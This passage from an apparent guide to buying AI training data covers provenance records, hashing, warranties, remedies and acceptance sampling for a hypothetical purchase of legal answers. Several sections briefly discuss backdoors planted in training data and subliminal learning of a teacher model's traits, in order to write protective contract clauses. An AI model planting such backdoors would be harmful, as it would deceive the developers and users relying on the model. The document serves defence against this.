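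A software bill of materials lists the components of a finished product so that its owner can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission published minimum elements for an AI version (G7, 2026). Its entries fall into seven groups, one of them for datasets. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the elements include hashes, licences, and the provenance and sensitivity of datasets. The elements are guidance, and the French agency, ANSSI, expects them to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

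The developer would write the bill of materials, and the whole hypothetical $2 million purchase might be a single entry in it. The document is useful for recording which models were trained on the dataset, but not for tracing the origin of a particular answer. For this purchase, the most practical choice is probably a Croissant 1.1 file with provenance for every row, plus an entry in the developer's bill of materials.

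### China's standard for training data

China's standard GB/T 45652-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, goes further than these voluntary formats in setting out what a developer should record about fine-tuning data. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but China's basic security standard for generative AI services refers developers to it for training data, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

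Under SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a developer that obtains data from another organisation must record the dataset's name and source, and keep the contract or licence. It must also review the seller's data, promises and supporting evidence. When it collects text that an AI service generated, it must record the provider, the version, the time of acquisition and a data identifier, but it need not record the prompt.

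Under the standard, an assessor checks compliance by drawing at least 1,000 examples for each type of source and looking at their metadata. For purchased data, that metadata need contain little more than the names of the dataset and the organisation. All 50,000 legal answers could carry the same two names and pass, though those names may not be enough to find a lawyer or a pasted advice note.

English-speaking readers may come across CSET's translation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), which covers only the 2024 draft. The final version exists in Chinese, but CSET had not seen a public copy when it published the translation in November 2025. The two versions differ on points that matter to a buyer. The draft put the model version and acquisition time in the metadata of every generated example, while the final version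 puts them in the collection records. The draft also set the metadata sample at 100 examples, compared with 1,000 in the final version.

The draft's rule on metadata is better for a buyer. If the version appears only in a collection record for a whole delivery, mixing two deliveries may make it impossible to tell which model wrote which row. Much of the standard has little to do with provenance. For example, the content that developers should filter out under the standard includes political material that the Chinese government prohibits.

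### Disclosure laws

Developers in California and the European Union need some of the facts in provenance records for public disclosures. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must state, among other things, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, when the data was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training. A developer can't say whether a purchased dataset includes copyrighted material unless the vendor kept a record of rights.

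The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of the training content for each new model, and they have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. The European Commission's template for the summary covers fine-tuning as well as earlier training. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no such duty because, under the Commission's guidelines, it counts as a provider only if it makes a large modification. The rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

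Article 10 of the same Act is more detailed but applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must have procedures covering the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, and must examine the data for bias. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

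The delay helps buyers less than it seems to. Data bought this year may well go into a system on sale in 2028, and by then the subcontractor may have closed and its workers moved on, so collecting the facts now is much easier. Both public summaries require only totals and general descriptions, so a developer could meet both requirements and still be unable to trace a single bad answer.

### Tracing examples back

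Audits of public datasets give some idea of how unreliable licence records can be. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time, and the licences given had error rates above 50%. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), the Initiative's later audit of nearly 4,000 datasets, found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use.

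Record-keeping may have improved since. In the first round of submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, where a licence field was compulsory, only 11.9% lacked licence information, though that figure doesn't include false entries. Eleven percent of the reviewers who answered a survey hadn't opened the datasets and had relied on the papers. All of this evidence concerns public data, which outsiders can check. Commercial vendors have more reason to keep good records, because customers pay them, but they also have more reason to hide bad ones.

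The buyer has to test the records itself. After a lot arrives, it should use a random number generator to pick sixty of the delivered rows, so that the vendor can't predict the choice, and ask for the evidence behind each one within three working days. That is long enough to retrieve the files but probably too short to forge them all convincingly.

The buyer needs different records depending on whether a lawyer or a model wrote the example. For a lawyer's answer, it needs the original submission, the edit history, and the agreement in which the lawyer transferred the rights. For a model's draft, it needs the saved request and reply, along with the provider's usage log or invoice. An invoice is especially good evidence because the vendor didn't write it. The buyer can also send the saved request to the same version of the model, if the provider still offers it. A mismatch proves little, though,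 because a model may answer the same request differently each time.

Licensed collections need a chain of contracts leading back to someone who owned the rights. Rights to a company's working records are harder to establish. An email thread may have six authors, of whom four worked for the seller and two were customers. Employment contracts may cover the employees, but the seller needs some other basis for including the customers' words and personal details.

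Suppose the buyer tests 60 pairs from lot 3 of the invented purchase. The vendor can't find the original submission for four of them. For three more, the lawyer signed the transfer of rights only after the buyer asked for it. Another two are recorded as lawyers' work but have a saved request to a language model. That makes nine failures, or 15%. If the sample is typical, about 750 of the 5,000 pairs in the lot have a similar problem, though a sample this small has a fairly wide margin of error. At 45 minutes a pair and $100 an hour, the test costs $4,500, a little over 2% of the price of the lot.

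The buyer should count the failures before it lets the vendor fix any. Otherwise the vendor will supply a missing agreement the following week, ask the buyer to change the score, and leave the hundreds of similar pairs outside the sample uncorrected. A document that arrives after the deadline should count as missing.

Some of the nine failures are more serious than others. The four missing submissions may come from one careless project manager, so the buyer should check whether they share a worker, a date or a subcontractor. The two mislabelled pairs are worse, because someone made a false record, and the buyer now has less reason to believe the entries it didn't test. The vendor's warranties determine what it owes for a false record.

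The buyer can also start from the subcontractor's payment records, either choosing ten workers and looking for their answers in the delivery or comparing total hours with total output. If lawyers supposedly wrote 2,500 of the pairs in a lot but were paid for only 40 hours, they spent less than a minute on each answer on average. Tracing individual rows might miss this, since every row could have a plausible lawyer's code and a properly signed agreement.

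A careful liar can still pass these checks. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out by hand leaves an original submission that looks genuine. A subcontractor that fabricates the submission, the edits and the agreement leaves no inconsistencies, but it would have to do this for every pair because it doesn't know which ones the buyer will choose.

### What hashes and signatures prove

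A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A buyer who has a trustworthy copy of the hash can recompute it on the delivered file and compare the two to see whether anything has changed.

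A single hash for a whole lot shows that something changed but not where. The vendor should hash each row, put the 5,000 hashes in a list and hash the list. The buyer can then find an altered row and see whether any were added or removed. The contract has to specify exactly how to turn a row into a string of bytes, or a harmless difference in line endings will look like tampering.

The Croissant metadata format has a field for SHA-256 hashes, which MLCommons strongly recommends for datasets with numbered versions. The buyer needs to recompute these hashes. The opening example in the specification has two entries in this field with only 32 characters each, half the proper length. They are presumably illustrations, but a checker that only tested whether the field was filled in would accept them.

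A hash by itself doesn't show who supplied the file. An intruder who can change both the data and the list of hashes can calculate new ones. To guard against this, the vendor can digitally sign the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The buyer should get the public key through a separate channel, well before delivery. Even then, a valid signature proves only that someone with access to the private key signed this exact list. The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM packages had the library's real publishing passwords, and attackers with a stolen signing key could similarly produce a valid signature for altered data.

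The timing of the hash matters as much as the method. If the vendor first hashes the files on delivery day, the buyer can't use those hashes to detect earlier tampering. A Mercor customer who already held hashes from before March 24 could have checked for later alterations in minutes, without relying on Mercor's backups.

Early hashes also make it harder to invent records afterwards. Each week, the vendor can send the buyer hashes of the original submissions while keeping the submissions themselves. When the buyer later picks a pair to trace, the vendor has to produce a text that matches a hash from that week. The vendor should add a random string to each submission before hashing, and keep that string, because otherwise someone who guessed a short text could confirm the guess. A match shows that the submission existed when the vendor sent the hash, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote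 it.

Some software makers sign a statement of how they built a program, and a data vendor could sign its processing steps in the same way. This would give the buyer better evidence that the vendor ran a particular filter on a particular file. The buyer would still have to trust the vendor about what went in, and the filter might have missed faults in the data. Even if a vendor truthfully documented, hashed and signed every row that a teacher model produced, a student model trained on those rows could still pick up the teacher's unwanted traits.

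## Warranties, indemnities and remedies

A buyer that finds a false entry in a provenance record can get money back only if the vendor had a legal duty to make that entry accurate. The surest source of that duty is a warranty in the contract. Without one, the law may still impose the duty, but the rules for data are patchy, and the United Nations has not finished its text on data contracts.

### What the law adds to a silent contract

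Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in almost every US state, and its default terms would suit a data buyer well. A merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on its judgement, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. A merchant also promises that nobody else has a rightful infringement claim over the goods. However, a buyer that supplies specifications must protect the seller from any such claims that result from following them, which could affect a developer ordering bespoke data.

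It is doubtful that a dataset counts as goods, though. The Code defines goods as things that are movable at the time of sale, and Bexis (2023) notes that most courts exclude general intangibles. Software has raised the same problem for decades. Courts have been unable to settle whether it is a good or a service, so they ask which is the predominant purpose of the contract (Gottlieb, 2015). In the hypothetical purchase of legal answers, the vendor recruits lawyers, manages their work and delivers files, so a court could easily decide that the developer bought a service. Gottlieb prefers to apply the American Law Institute's principles for software contracts to deals that substantially involve software, but those principles exclude digital databases.

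There is a respectable argument that Article 2 does apply to licensed datasets. *Uniform Commercial Code & Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, a guide for organisations that license electronic resources, draws on commercial software cases to argue that such resources are probably digital goods and that licensing them can be a sale, but it acknowledges that courts have not expressly addressed the question. A cautious buyer should assume that Article 2 does not apply. Even if it does, a vendor can remove most of the default terms by selling the data "as is".

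The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) proposes terms written for data. The principles are not law, but courts can borrow from them and parties can adopt them by reference. Under Principle 7, data must match the supplier's descriptions and samples. A supplier in the business of selling such data must also meet the quality that buyers would reasonably expect. If intellectual property law protects the data, the supplier has to give the buyer a legal right that holds against third parties. The supplier may keep a copy and sell it to others, so a buyer that wants exclusivity has to write it into the contract.

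The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted default rules for data contracts. Under article 8 of its *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (February 2026), data must have the agreed quantity, quality and description. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it must also have the characteristics a buyer could reasonably expect, suit any particular purpose that the buyer disclosed and relied on the vendor to meet, and match any sample. In its explanatory note, UNCITRAL counts traceability (assurance about where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it) as part of quality. A buyer could therefore argue that a false provenance record is a defect in the data itself.

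The UNCITRAL draft is weaker on copyright. The vendor must supply data free of third-party claims that would impede its use, but this covers only claims that the vendor "knew or could not have been unaware of" when it signed. Suppose one of the lawyers pasted a former firm's advice note into an answer and told nobody. The vendor has probably failed to give the buyer a good right to that answer under the ALI/ELI Principles, but may owe nothing under the UNCITRAL draft. The draft's separate duty to provide data in compliance with the law has no such knowledge requirement, but according to the explanatory note it mainly concerns regulation, such as privacy law.

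Article 8(5) would release the vendor from responsibility, under the default standards, for any fault that the buyer knew about or could not have missed when it signed. The article is still in square brackets because the negotiators have not agreed on it. Under it, a buyer that found that licences were missing during vetting, but bought anyway, could lose its claim. The contract can prevent this by stating that the buyer's investigations do not reduce the vendor's warranties.

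Article 12 leaves the consequences of a breach almost entirely to other law. It lets the buyer demand performance if the vendor provides the data late or in the wrong way, but gives no equivalent right if the data is faulty. The ALI/ELI Principles also leave remedies to national law.

In October 2025 the negotiators expected to submit a final text for adoption in summer 2026, according to *Regulation of data provision and digital commerce* by ICLRC, a research centre that attends the talks as an observer. They missed that date. Remedies dominated the March 2026 session in New York, according to ICLRC's *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV* (2026), because buyer and seller can both hold the same data, so the usual remedy of returning goods has no real equivalent. The delegates discussed erasing and repairing data. They also narrowed the duty to report data breaches, which would now cover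 only breaches of confidentiality, and only where the recipient has a duty of confidentiality.

UNCITRAL's working group is still completing the data rules, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). The texts that the Commission finalised in July concern investment disputes and arbitration, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. The scope of the data rules was still undecided in August, when UNCITRAL's *The "passive" provision of data* (2026) set out questions for a session in Vienna on October 5–9. One example discussed beforehand was a news publisher that lets a software company use its articles to develop an AI model. Some participants thought this might not be a "provision" of data, in which case the rules would not cover it. Since the negotiators have ruled out a treaty, a finished text would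 have legal force only in countries that enacted it.

Article 13 of the EU's Data Act gives European buyers some protection against one-sided terms. An unfair term about data does not bind a business if the other side imposed it. A term counts as imposed if the weaker party tried to negotiate it and could not influence it, and the party that supplied the term has to prove otherwise (Prighter's *Unfair Contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*). The buyer should therefore keep the email in which it asked for a higher cap. The rule does not cover the price or the main subject of the contract. On October 29, 2026, the Commission published optional model terms that comply with the rule, including a set for voluntary sharing of any kind of data (European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*). A buyer of training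 data would still have to add promises from the vendor about how it made the examples.

### Absolute promises and promises about knowledge

A vendor can warrant that something is true, or only that it knows of nothing to the contrary. If it warrants absolutely that no answer in the dataset infringes copyright, and one turns out to have been pasted from someone else's advice note, the vendor pays even if nobody at the company knew. If it warrants only that it knows of no infringement, the buyer bears the loss unless it can prove that the vendor knew. This second warranty gives the buyer little protection when the vendor asks its subcontractors no questions, because the vendor will then know very little about how the answers were written.

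The contract can narrow this gap by defining the vendor's knowledge to include what its subcontractors' managers know and what a list of agreed checks would have revealed. An absolute promise may also cost less than buyers feared. A vendor that sees a 1% chance of a $2 million claim might want about $20,000 to take on the risk, or 1% of the price of the 50,000 legal answers.

A buyer can reasonably insist on absolute warranties about things the vendor controls, such as its contracts with writers and its own use of AI. For the acts of outsiders, an honest vendor can often warrant only that it knows of no problem after carrying out specified checks.

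### Clauses on rights and origin

The promise about the right to sell should mention AI training, because a licence to store or display a text may not extend to it:

> Vendor owns the Data or has written permission to supply it to Buyer for training and testing AI models, and that use will not infringe any third party's rights.

A vendor will usually object that it relies on hundreds of freelancers and cannot check what each one copied, but the buyer is even less able to check. A reasonable compromise is to keep the warranty absolute but exclude claims caused by the buyer's own material, such as questions it took from a publisher's exam book. The contract should also include an indemnity, so that if a third party sues, the buyer need not first show that the vendor breached the warranty. The vendor will want control of the defence in return, which is fair as long as it cannot settle by agreeing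 that the buyer will withdraw its model.

The clause on personal information is harder to word, because consent is only one of the legal grounds for using it. Scale AI relies on "legitimate interests" for its screen recordings, for instance. The vendor will therefore resist a flat promise that everyone consented, and the buyer should accept something broader:

> Vendor has given every notice and obtained every consent that the law requires for Buyer to use the personal information in the Data as described in Schedule 1. Vendor will identify the affected rows within five days if anyone withdraws consent.

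Without the second sentence, the buyer may have no claim over later changes. Under the ALI/ELI Principles, the supplier must put the buyer in a rightful position when it delivers the data, but is not liable merely because the use becomes wrongful afterwards. The vendor may object that it cannot find one person's words among half a million messages. If that is true, it cannot honour a withdrawal either, and the buyer should consider not buying that collection.

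The next clause turns the provenance record into a set of promises:

> The provenance record for each example accurately states who or what created it, when, and every later change.

The vendor can reasonably object here that one wrong date in 50,000 records would put it in breach. The parties can allow errors in, say, 1% of rows for minor fields, but no deliberate falsification. The earlier test of lot 3 found two machine-written pairs recorded as lawyers' work. That is 3.3% of the sample, equivalent to about 167 pairs in the lot, and authorship is not a minor field. Under this clause the buyer could demand a full check of the lot at the vendor's expense.

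The buyer also needs the names of the machines:

> Schedule 2 lists the provider, name and exact version of every AI model that wrote, rewrote, translated, selected or graded any part of the Data.

The vendor should disclose every model that generated, rewrote or selected answers, because a disclosure that covers only "generation" can leave out the other two uses. Subcontractors tend to call the list of models a trade secret. The buyer can offer to keep it confidential, or to have an independent lawyer hold the supporting invoices, but should still require the names. A supplier may also be reluctant to name a model because the model's owner forbids this use of its output, in which case the supplier's right to sell the data is in question.

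Disclosure needs a matching promise that the list is complete:

> Except as listed in Schedule 2, no part of the Data is the output of an AI system.

Vendors of human work probably resist a warranty that no answer is machine-written more than any other clause. They have some reason to, since a lawyer hired to write answers can copy them from a chatbot on a phone. The vendor could give the promise absolutely for its own staff and its subcontractors' systems. For individual freelancers, it could promise to run the agreed identity and screen checks and to replace any answer that later proves to be machine-written. Replacement alone deters little. If a human answer costs $40 and a machine's costs $4, a vendor that passes off 167 machine answers as human saves about $6,000, and if caught only has to supply the human answers it already owed. A right to reject the whole lot puts $200,000 at risk.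 A fixed payment for each false row could also work, but the European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* lists bans on excessive agreed damages among the rules that a contract cannot override, so the sum should bear some relation to the buyer's likely loss.

### Clauses on quality and security

Quality promises are useless without a measurement. The UNCITRAL draft includes accuracy, completeness and currency among the characteristics to consider, but has no numbers for any of them. *UN Model Clauses on Data Contracts*, a law firm's commentary, points out that parties regularly dispute how good, complete and up to date data has to be, and expects sellers of training data to find vague descriptions of quality harder to sustain. For the legal answers, the clause could be:

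> At least 98% of the answers in each lot will be legally correct on the date of delivery, as measured by the test in Schedule 4. Passing the test does not waive any other warranty.

The 98% figure is only an example, and how much confidence a pass justifies depends on the sampling plan. The date protects the vendor against later changes in employment law. Vendors will object that competent lawyers disagree, so the schedule should name a third lawyer to settle disputed answers. The last sentence protects the buyer, because without it the vendor may argue that a lot that passed a test of legal accuracy has passed for every purpose.

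Tampering calls for a promise in two halves:

> Vendor and its subcontractors have not altered the Data to cause undisclosed behaviour in a model trained on it. After making the checks in Schedule 5, Vendor knows of no such alteration by anyone else.

If a subcontractor's employee plants a backdoor, the vendor is liable whether or not it knew. The second sentence of the clause covers backdoors planted by an intruder. A vendor may ask to limit both sentences to what it knew, arguing that nobody can inspect 50,000 answers for a trigger that looks like ordinary English. But the vendor, not the buyer, chose the people who could edit the files. The word "integrity" is no substitute for this clause. UNCITRAL uses it for data that remains unaltered and free of malicious software, which doesn't rule out poisoned answers that a freelancer wrote from the start, because nothing was altered and the answers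 contain no software.

Notice of incidents is a promise about the future, and speed is worth more than detail:

> Vendor will notify Buyer within 48 hours of learning that anyone may have gained unauthorised access to systems that store or can change the Data.

Vendors worry that an early notice of an intrusion will be a false alarm or will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, so the contract can state that a notice is not an admission of fault. The buyer should press for the words "or can change it" in the notice duty. A duty limited to confidentiality, like the one the UNCITRAL delegates settled on in March, would not require a vendor to report an intruder who altered rows without copying any. The duty should last as long as the buyer's right to claim and should cover subcontractors.

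### Copyright claims and deletion orders

A buyer can infringe copyright even if it bought the dataset in good faith. It makes its own copies when it downloads the files, backs them up and trains on them, and under US law the copyright owner does not have to prove that the buyer knew of or intended the infringement. The buyer may have a defence, such as fair use, but the vendor's assurance that the data was licensed is not a defence.

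If the copyright owner registered the work in time, it can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court may reduce the award to as little as $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect a problem. If 300 of the legal answers each copy a different registered article, the ordinary range is $225,000 to $9 million, and the minimum for an innocent buyer is $60,000. Few law firms register their advice notes, so a claim over one of those would more likely concern actual losses, confidentiality and an order to stop using the text. The buyer should keep its vetting file, partly because it is the best evidence that the buyer had no reason for suspicion.

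Anthropic's settlement with authors is the best-known example of how large such claims can become. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training its models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The Rio Times reported in November 2026 that the settlement had received final approval in July. The case shows that a developer may have to pay for how it obtained its copies even when a court finds the training lawful. It does not establish what an innocent buyer would owe, because Anthropic fetched the files itself. At $3,000 a work, a vendor's $2 million indemnity would cover 666 works.

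A regulator may order a company to delete a model as well as the data used to train it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. The case did not involve a buyer, because Everalbum had collected the photos itself. But the reasoning that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use could extend to a company that bought the data, particularly if it ignored warning signs.

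Suppose a deletion order takes the legal assistant offline for six weeks, at $500,000 a week in lost revenue, and retraining and testing cost another $1 million. The total is $4 million, twice the price of the entire dataset, even if only one lot was at fault. A developer can delete 5,000 rows in seconds, but it has no dependable way to remove their influence from a trained model. It would normally have to retrain from a version that predates the bad lot. It might also have to delete any later model that learned from the first one's answers.

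### Caps, insurance and insolvent vendors

Nearly every vendor will cap its liability, often at the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim. Such a cap can fall to zero. If the buyer pays for the last of its ten lots in March 2027 and discovers the pasted advice notes in June 2028, it has paid nothing in the preceding twelve months. The buyer should ask for a fixed sum, or for all the fees paid or payable under the contract. It should also check whether the cap applies to each lot, since a cap of $200,000 per lot is much less useful than $2 million overall when one bad lot has spoiled the model.

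Many contracts exempt some promises from the ordinary liability cap or give them a higher one. Liability for fraud and deliberate falsification should have no cap. For third-party copyright claims and breaches of confidentiality, a vendor might accept a cap of three times the dataset's price. It will usually refuse unlimited liability for innocent mistakes, and a small firm that agreed to it could still pay only what it has.

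Insurance can make a small firm's promise worth more, but the buyer has to read the policy itself, because a certificate may show only the limit and dates. Professional liability policies generally cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the work was done. A vendor that cancels its policy a month after delivery is uninsured for a fault that surfaces the next year, so the contract should require it to maintain cover until the deadline for claims. Common exclusions include deliberate wrongdoing, some intellectual property claims, and liability that exists only because the vendor promised more than the law required. That last exclusion could leave many of the clauses above uninsured. Other claimants may also be paid first. If a breach affected 40,000 people, as Mercor's may have, paying each of them $250 would exhaust a $10 million policy and leave nothing for customers.

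When a vendor becomes insolvent, a buyer with a warranty claim is normally an unsecured creditor and collects a fraction of what it is owed, if anything. Buyers of failed companies' records usually face this problem, because the seller is about to dissolve, bankruptcy estates commonly sell assets without warranties, and a founder who netted $25,000 will not fund a copyright defence. These buyers should treat the warranties as close to worthless and spend their money on checking the rights before they buy.

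If the vendor is a going concern, the buyer's best security is money it has not yet paid. The developer could hold back 10% of each payment, $200,000 in all, until a year after the last lot. The contract should also give it an express right to deduct its losses from later payments. Vendors dislike these terms because they have to pay their freelancers now. They may ask for an escrow account, in which a neutral party holds the money, and this works just as well for the buyer. If the vendor belongs to a richer group, a guarantee from the parent company may be better still.

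### Deadlines and remedies

A warranty claim can expire before anyone could find the defect. If Article 2 applies, the buyer has four years to sue, normally counted from delivery, whether or not the buyer knows about the defect. The contract can shorten that period to as little as one year but cannot extend it. If the contract falls outside Article 2, state law sets the period, which in New York is six years for most contracts. A buyer under Article 2 also loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the breach.

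Vendors often propose a 90-day warranty, which is long enough to find faults that show up when someone reads the data, such as a wrong notice period. But the developer may take three months to train and test its model and another month to release it. Faults that appear only in the model's behaviour would then surface after the warranty had expired. A warranty of three years from the final lot would match the audit right. If the vendor finds three years too long for every warranty, the parties could agree on 90 days for accuracy and three years for rights, false records and tampering.

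Rejection is the buyer's strongest remedy, because it happens before payment. For a single delivery of goods, Article 2 in principle lets the buyer reject for any departure from the contract. Delivery in ten lots would make it an instalment contract, under which the buyer can reject a lot only if the fault substantially reduces its value and the vendor can't cure it. The parties should replace both rules with their own test, to avoid a dispute over what "substantially" means for 5,000 legal answers.

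Replacement suits faults that the buyer finds early, because corrected data doesn't help much once a model has learned from the faulty version. Some UNCITRAL delegates have observed that a supplier can readily cure faulty data by updating it or sending it again, though that may apply better to a price list than to training data. The contract should set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and require the replacement to pass the same checks. It should also let the buyer insist on a different team, since the people who produced 750 badly documented pairs may well repeat their mistakes.

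A vendor that refunds the price will want its data back. Rules from UNCITRAL and from the American Law Institute and European Law Institute would let the buyer satisfy a duty to return the data by erasing its copies, provided that the supplier still has one. Neither rule settles what happens to a model already trained on the data. The vendor could argue that a buyer with a full refund and a working model got the data for free, and the buyer could reply that it had to repair the model at its own expense. The contract should state whether a refund obliges the buyer to delete the model, and the buyer should refuse that obligation unless the law requires deletion.

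A refund may also fall well short of the loss. The usual measure of damages for defective goods that the buyer has kept is the difference between their value as promised and their value as delivered, which for this dataset could hardly exceed $2 million. Retraining and lost sales come on top, and vendors commonly exclude such "consequential" losses. The buyer can avoid the argument by naming the costs that matter:

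> If a breach makes it reasonable to withdraw or retrain a model, Vendor will pay for the computing, staff time and testing needed to replace it. These costs are direct losses and count towards the cap.

The vendor will object that it does not know how large the model is or how many other datasets went into it. Capping the vendor's liability for retraining costs, perhaps at the price of the data, would address that objection. It is harder to get a vendor to cover lost revenue, and most buyers will have to bear that loss or insure against it themselves.

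### What a warranty is worth

The vendor pays only if the data is defective, the buyer finds out before the deadline, and the buyer can prove a breach. For one kind of defect, and ignoring legal costs, the expected payment is

$$V = P(\text{defect}) \times P(\text{found in time}) \times P(\text{proved}) \times \min(\text{loss}, \text{cap})$$

The table compares a visible defect, such as widespread legal errors, with a hidden one, such as a backdoor. All the inputs are invented, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

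| | Visible defect | Hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the data has the defect | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the buyer finds it in time | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the buyer proves a breach | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Loss if the defect is present | $3 million | $10 million |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | $2 million | $2 million |
| Buyer's expected loss | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of the warranty | $144,000 | $100 |

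The warranty covers nearly half of the expected loss from the visible defect but only 0.1% of the expected loss from the hidden one. A higher cap hardly changes this. With a cap of $10 million, the warranty against the hidden defect would be worth $500. If the buyer kept the $2 million cap but raised its chance of finding the defect to one in two, the warranty would be worth $1,000. Raising the chance of proof to one in two as well would make it worth $5,000, or 5% of the expected loss.

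A breach is hard to prove because the buyer has to show that the data caused the model's behaviour and that the fault was there at delivery. The vendor will suggest that the original model, another dataset or an intruder at the buyer's offices was to blame. Hashes of the delivered rows help the buyer rule out tampering by an intruder, but not the other two explanations. With subliminal learning, the buyer may have no breach to prove, since all the vendor's promises could be true. A buyer could ask for a warranty about the behaviour of a model trained on the data by an agreed method, but the vendor would reasonably object that it controls neither the starting model nor the training.

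The formula leaves out the vendor's ability to pay. If the vendor has an even chance of being insolvent by the time of the claim, both values halve. The formula also leaves out some benefits. If a vendor refuses to promise that lawyers wrote the answers, the buyer learns something useful before spending anything. The threat of a claim may also make the vendor more careful.

That incentive is strong only for defects that the buyer is likely to catch. In this example, a check that eliminated the risk of the visible defect would save the vendor $144,000 in expected claims, so the vendor has good reason to pay $50,000 for it. A $50,000 check that eliminated the risk of the hidden defect would save the buyer $100,000 in expected losses but the vendor only $100. The vendor won't run that check to protect itself, so a buyer that wants it has to specify it in the contract and expect to pay for it.

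## Acceptance testing by sampling

The buyer checks each lot itself on arrival, using the acceptance test in a schedule to the contract. In the hypothetical purchase, the test checks whether at least 98% of the legal answers in the lot are correct. Such schedules are easy to write badly. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) report in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that people who check labelled data mostly choose the sample size without statistical justification.

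### Running the test

The parties first have to agree on what counts as a defect and how serious each kind is. Three levels would be enough for the legal answers. A critical defect casts doubt on the whole lot, for example a client's name from another law firm's file. A major defect would mislead a user, like the wrong notice period in the answer about the café waiter. A minor defect, such as a clumsy sentence, only needs some editing by the buyer. Each level needs its own limit, because under a single limit of three defects the buyer would reject a lot with four typing errors but accept one with three stolen documents.

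The schedule should also state whether an answer with three wrong statements counts as one defect or three. Counting each defective answer once is simpler, and it matches a promise about the percentage of correct answers.

Even careful definitions leave gaps. Two good lawyers could differ on how to classify an answer that is right in general but omits an exception that applies in one state. The reviewers should therefore try the rules on a few dozen pairs before the first real lot. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that uses such disagreements to look for faults in the written instructions. In two applications, rewriting the unclear parts reduced the errors they had caused. The labellers there were language models, which depend on the written text more than people who have trained together do, but lawyers from two firms who have never met are similarly dependent on it.

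The buyer draws the sample only after the vendor has delivered the whole lot and its hashes. A random number generator gives every row the same chance of selection, whereas a person who scrolls through the file and picks rows "at random" will favor some rows without knowing which. *ISPM 31* (2008), an International Plant Protection Convention standard for inspecting shipments of plants for pests, includes this warning, and its sampling arithmetic also applies to datasets.

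The same standard recommends stratified sampling, dividing the lot into groups and drawing from each, whenever the inspector has some idea where the problems are. Suppose the two subcontractors each supplied half of a lot, and 0.5% of the lawyers' answers and 5.5% of the machine drafts have major defects. If the buyer reads 100 pairs from each half and allows one major defect in each sample, the lawyers' half passes 91% of the time and the machine-drafted half 2%. A buyer that must accept or reject each lot as a whole would therefore do better to receive each subcontractor's work as a separate lot.

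Sampling rows at random from the whole dataset is more likely to catch a bad worker than sampling by worker, though the files are easier to handle by worker. Suppose 50 people wrote 100 pairs each and one of them pasted in only nonsense, which makes 2% of the lot bad. A random draw of 200 rows has a less than 2% chance of missing this person's work completely, compared with 80% for a buyer that reads 20 pairs from each of ten randomly chosen workers.

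Two reviewers then read every sampled pair. Neither sees the other's verdicts, the name of the subcontractor or the score from any AI-text detector. A lawyer who knows a machine drafted an answer will probably read it more suspiciously. If the reviewers disagree about a pair, the third lawyer named in the contract decides, without knowing which reviewer took which side. At five minutes a pair and $400 an hour, two readings cost about $67, more than the $40 the buyer is paying for the pair. A sample of 200 costs about $13,300, or just under 7% of the price of the lot.

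Finally, the buyer applies the limit and records the result. The record should include the lot's hash, the sampled row numbers, the version of the rules, every verdict and the third lawyer's reasons. If the lot fails, the contract's remedies apply, and the vendor should not get a second draw from the same lot. A lot with 3% defects has about a 15% chance of passing the test set out below (200 pairs, up to three defects), but a 38% chance of passing at least once in three draws.

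### Measuring the reviewers

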